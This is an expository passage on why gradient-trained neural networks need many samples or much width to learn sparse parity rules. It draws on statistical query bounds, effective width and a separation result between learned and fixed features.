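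With n = 100 and k = 5, there are about 75 million possible parity rules, so the VC-dimension is at most 26. Any wrong rule disagrees with the right one on half of all inputs, so it fits N random examples with probability 2^(−N). After 33 examples, the probability that only the right rule still fits is above 99%. A computer can find it by trying all the rules or, if k is not limited, by solving a system of linear equations. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) notes that researchers strongly believe standard networks with standard gradient training cannot learn parities efficiently, although specially built networks can imitate the linear-equation method.

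*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) relates this difficulty to width. Once the k inputs are known, a network with about k hidden units can represent the rule. Finding those inputs requires a gradient that depends on the rule, but most gradients barely depend on it.

The signal for one weight is the average of the label times a function q of the input, where q depends on the current weights. Different parity rules are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of q with all the rules add up to at most 1 (for the usual activations). If the learner can measure averages only to within an error of τ, q can identify at most 1/τ² rules. A network with P hidden units has nP input weights, which together can identify at most nP/τ² rules. If this is much smaller than the number of rules, the network cannot distinguish most rules from one another,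 and its hidden units receive no useful signal.

An average over N fresh examples has an error of about 1/√N, so we can replace τ² by 1/N. The condition then becomes

N · P ≥ C(n, k)/n

where C(n, k) is the number of rules. For n = 100 and k = 5, the right-hand side is about 750,000. A network with 100 units would need at least 7,500 samples, compared with the 33 that are enough in principle. For fixed k, the product N · P grows like n^(k−1).

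Singh and colleagues state their result in terms of effective width, roughly the number of units that do not duplicate combinations of other units. Extra units help only if they add new signals. Their general theorem gives a bound smaller than n^(k−1) by a factor of n, and they obtain the full n^(k−1) by ignoring the signs of the weights. They also show that units that each read a small group of inputs can achieve this order up to logarithms. Smaller groups give stronger signals, but more of them are needed to cover all combinations.

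Converting τ to a number of samples relies on a modelling assumption that is exact only while the hidden weights stay fixed. Actual gradient descent might extract more from individual examples than an average reveals. Singh and colleagues tested the prediction for k = 3 and 5 to 11 inputs. They summed an estimate of the effective width over all training steps, and the total needed to reach a given accuracy grew roughly like n², as predicted. In runs with ten inputs, wider networks kept fitting the training data faster, but beyond a certain width they no longer learned the rule faster. Singh and colleagues suggest that at those widths the output layer fits the sample before the hidden layer has found the relevant inputs.

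Gradient training can also succeed on every distribution of inputs. Barzilai considers rules over m blocks of m² binary variables. Each block has required values for some of its variables, and the label is +1 if at least one block matches its required values. A ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by one gradient step on the hidden units and then by gradient descent on the output weights, learns every such rule on every input distribution. Training takes time e^(m^(2/3)), up to logarithms in the exponent. A linear classifier on any fixed set of features would need exponentially many features in m. The class has at most 3^(m³) rules, so its VC-dimension is at most 1.6·m³, and a learner with unlimited computing time needs only polynomially many samples.
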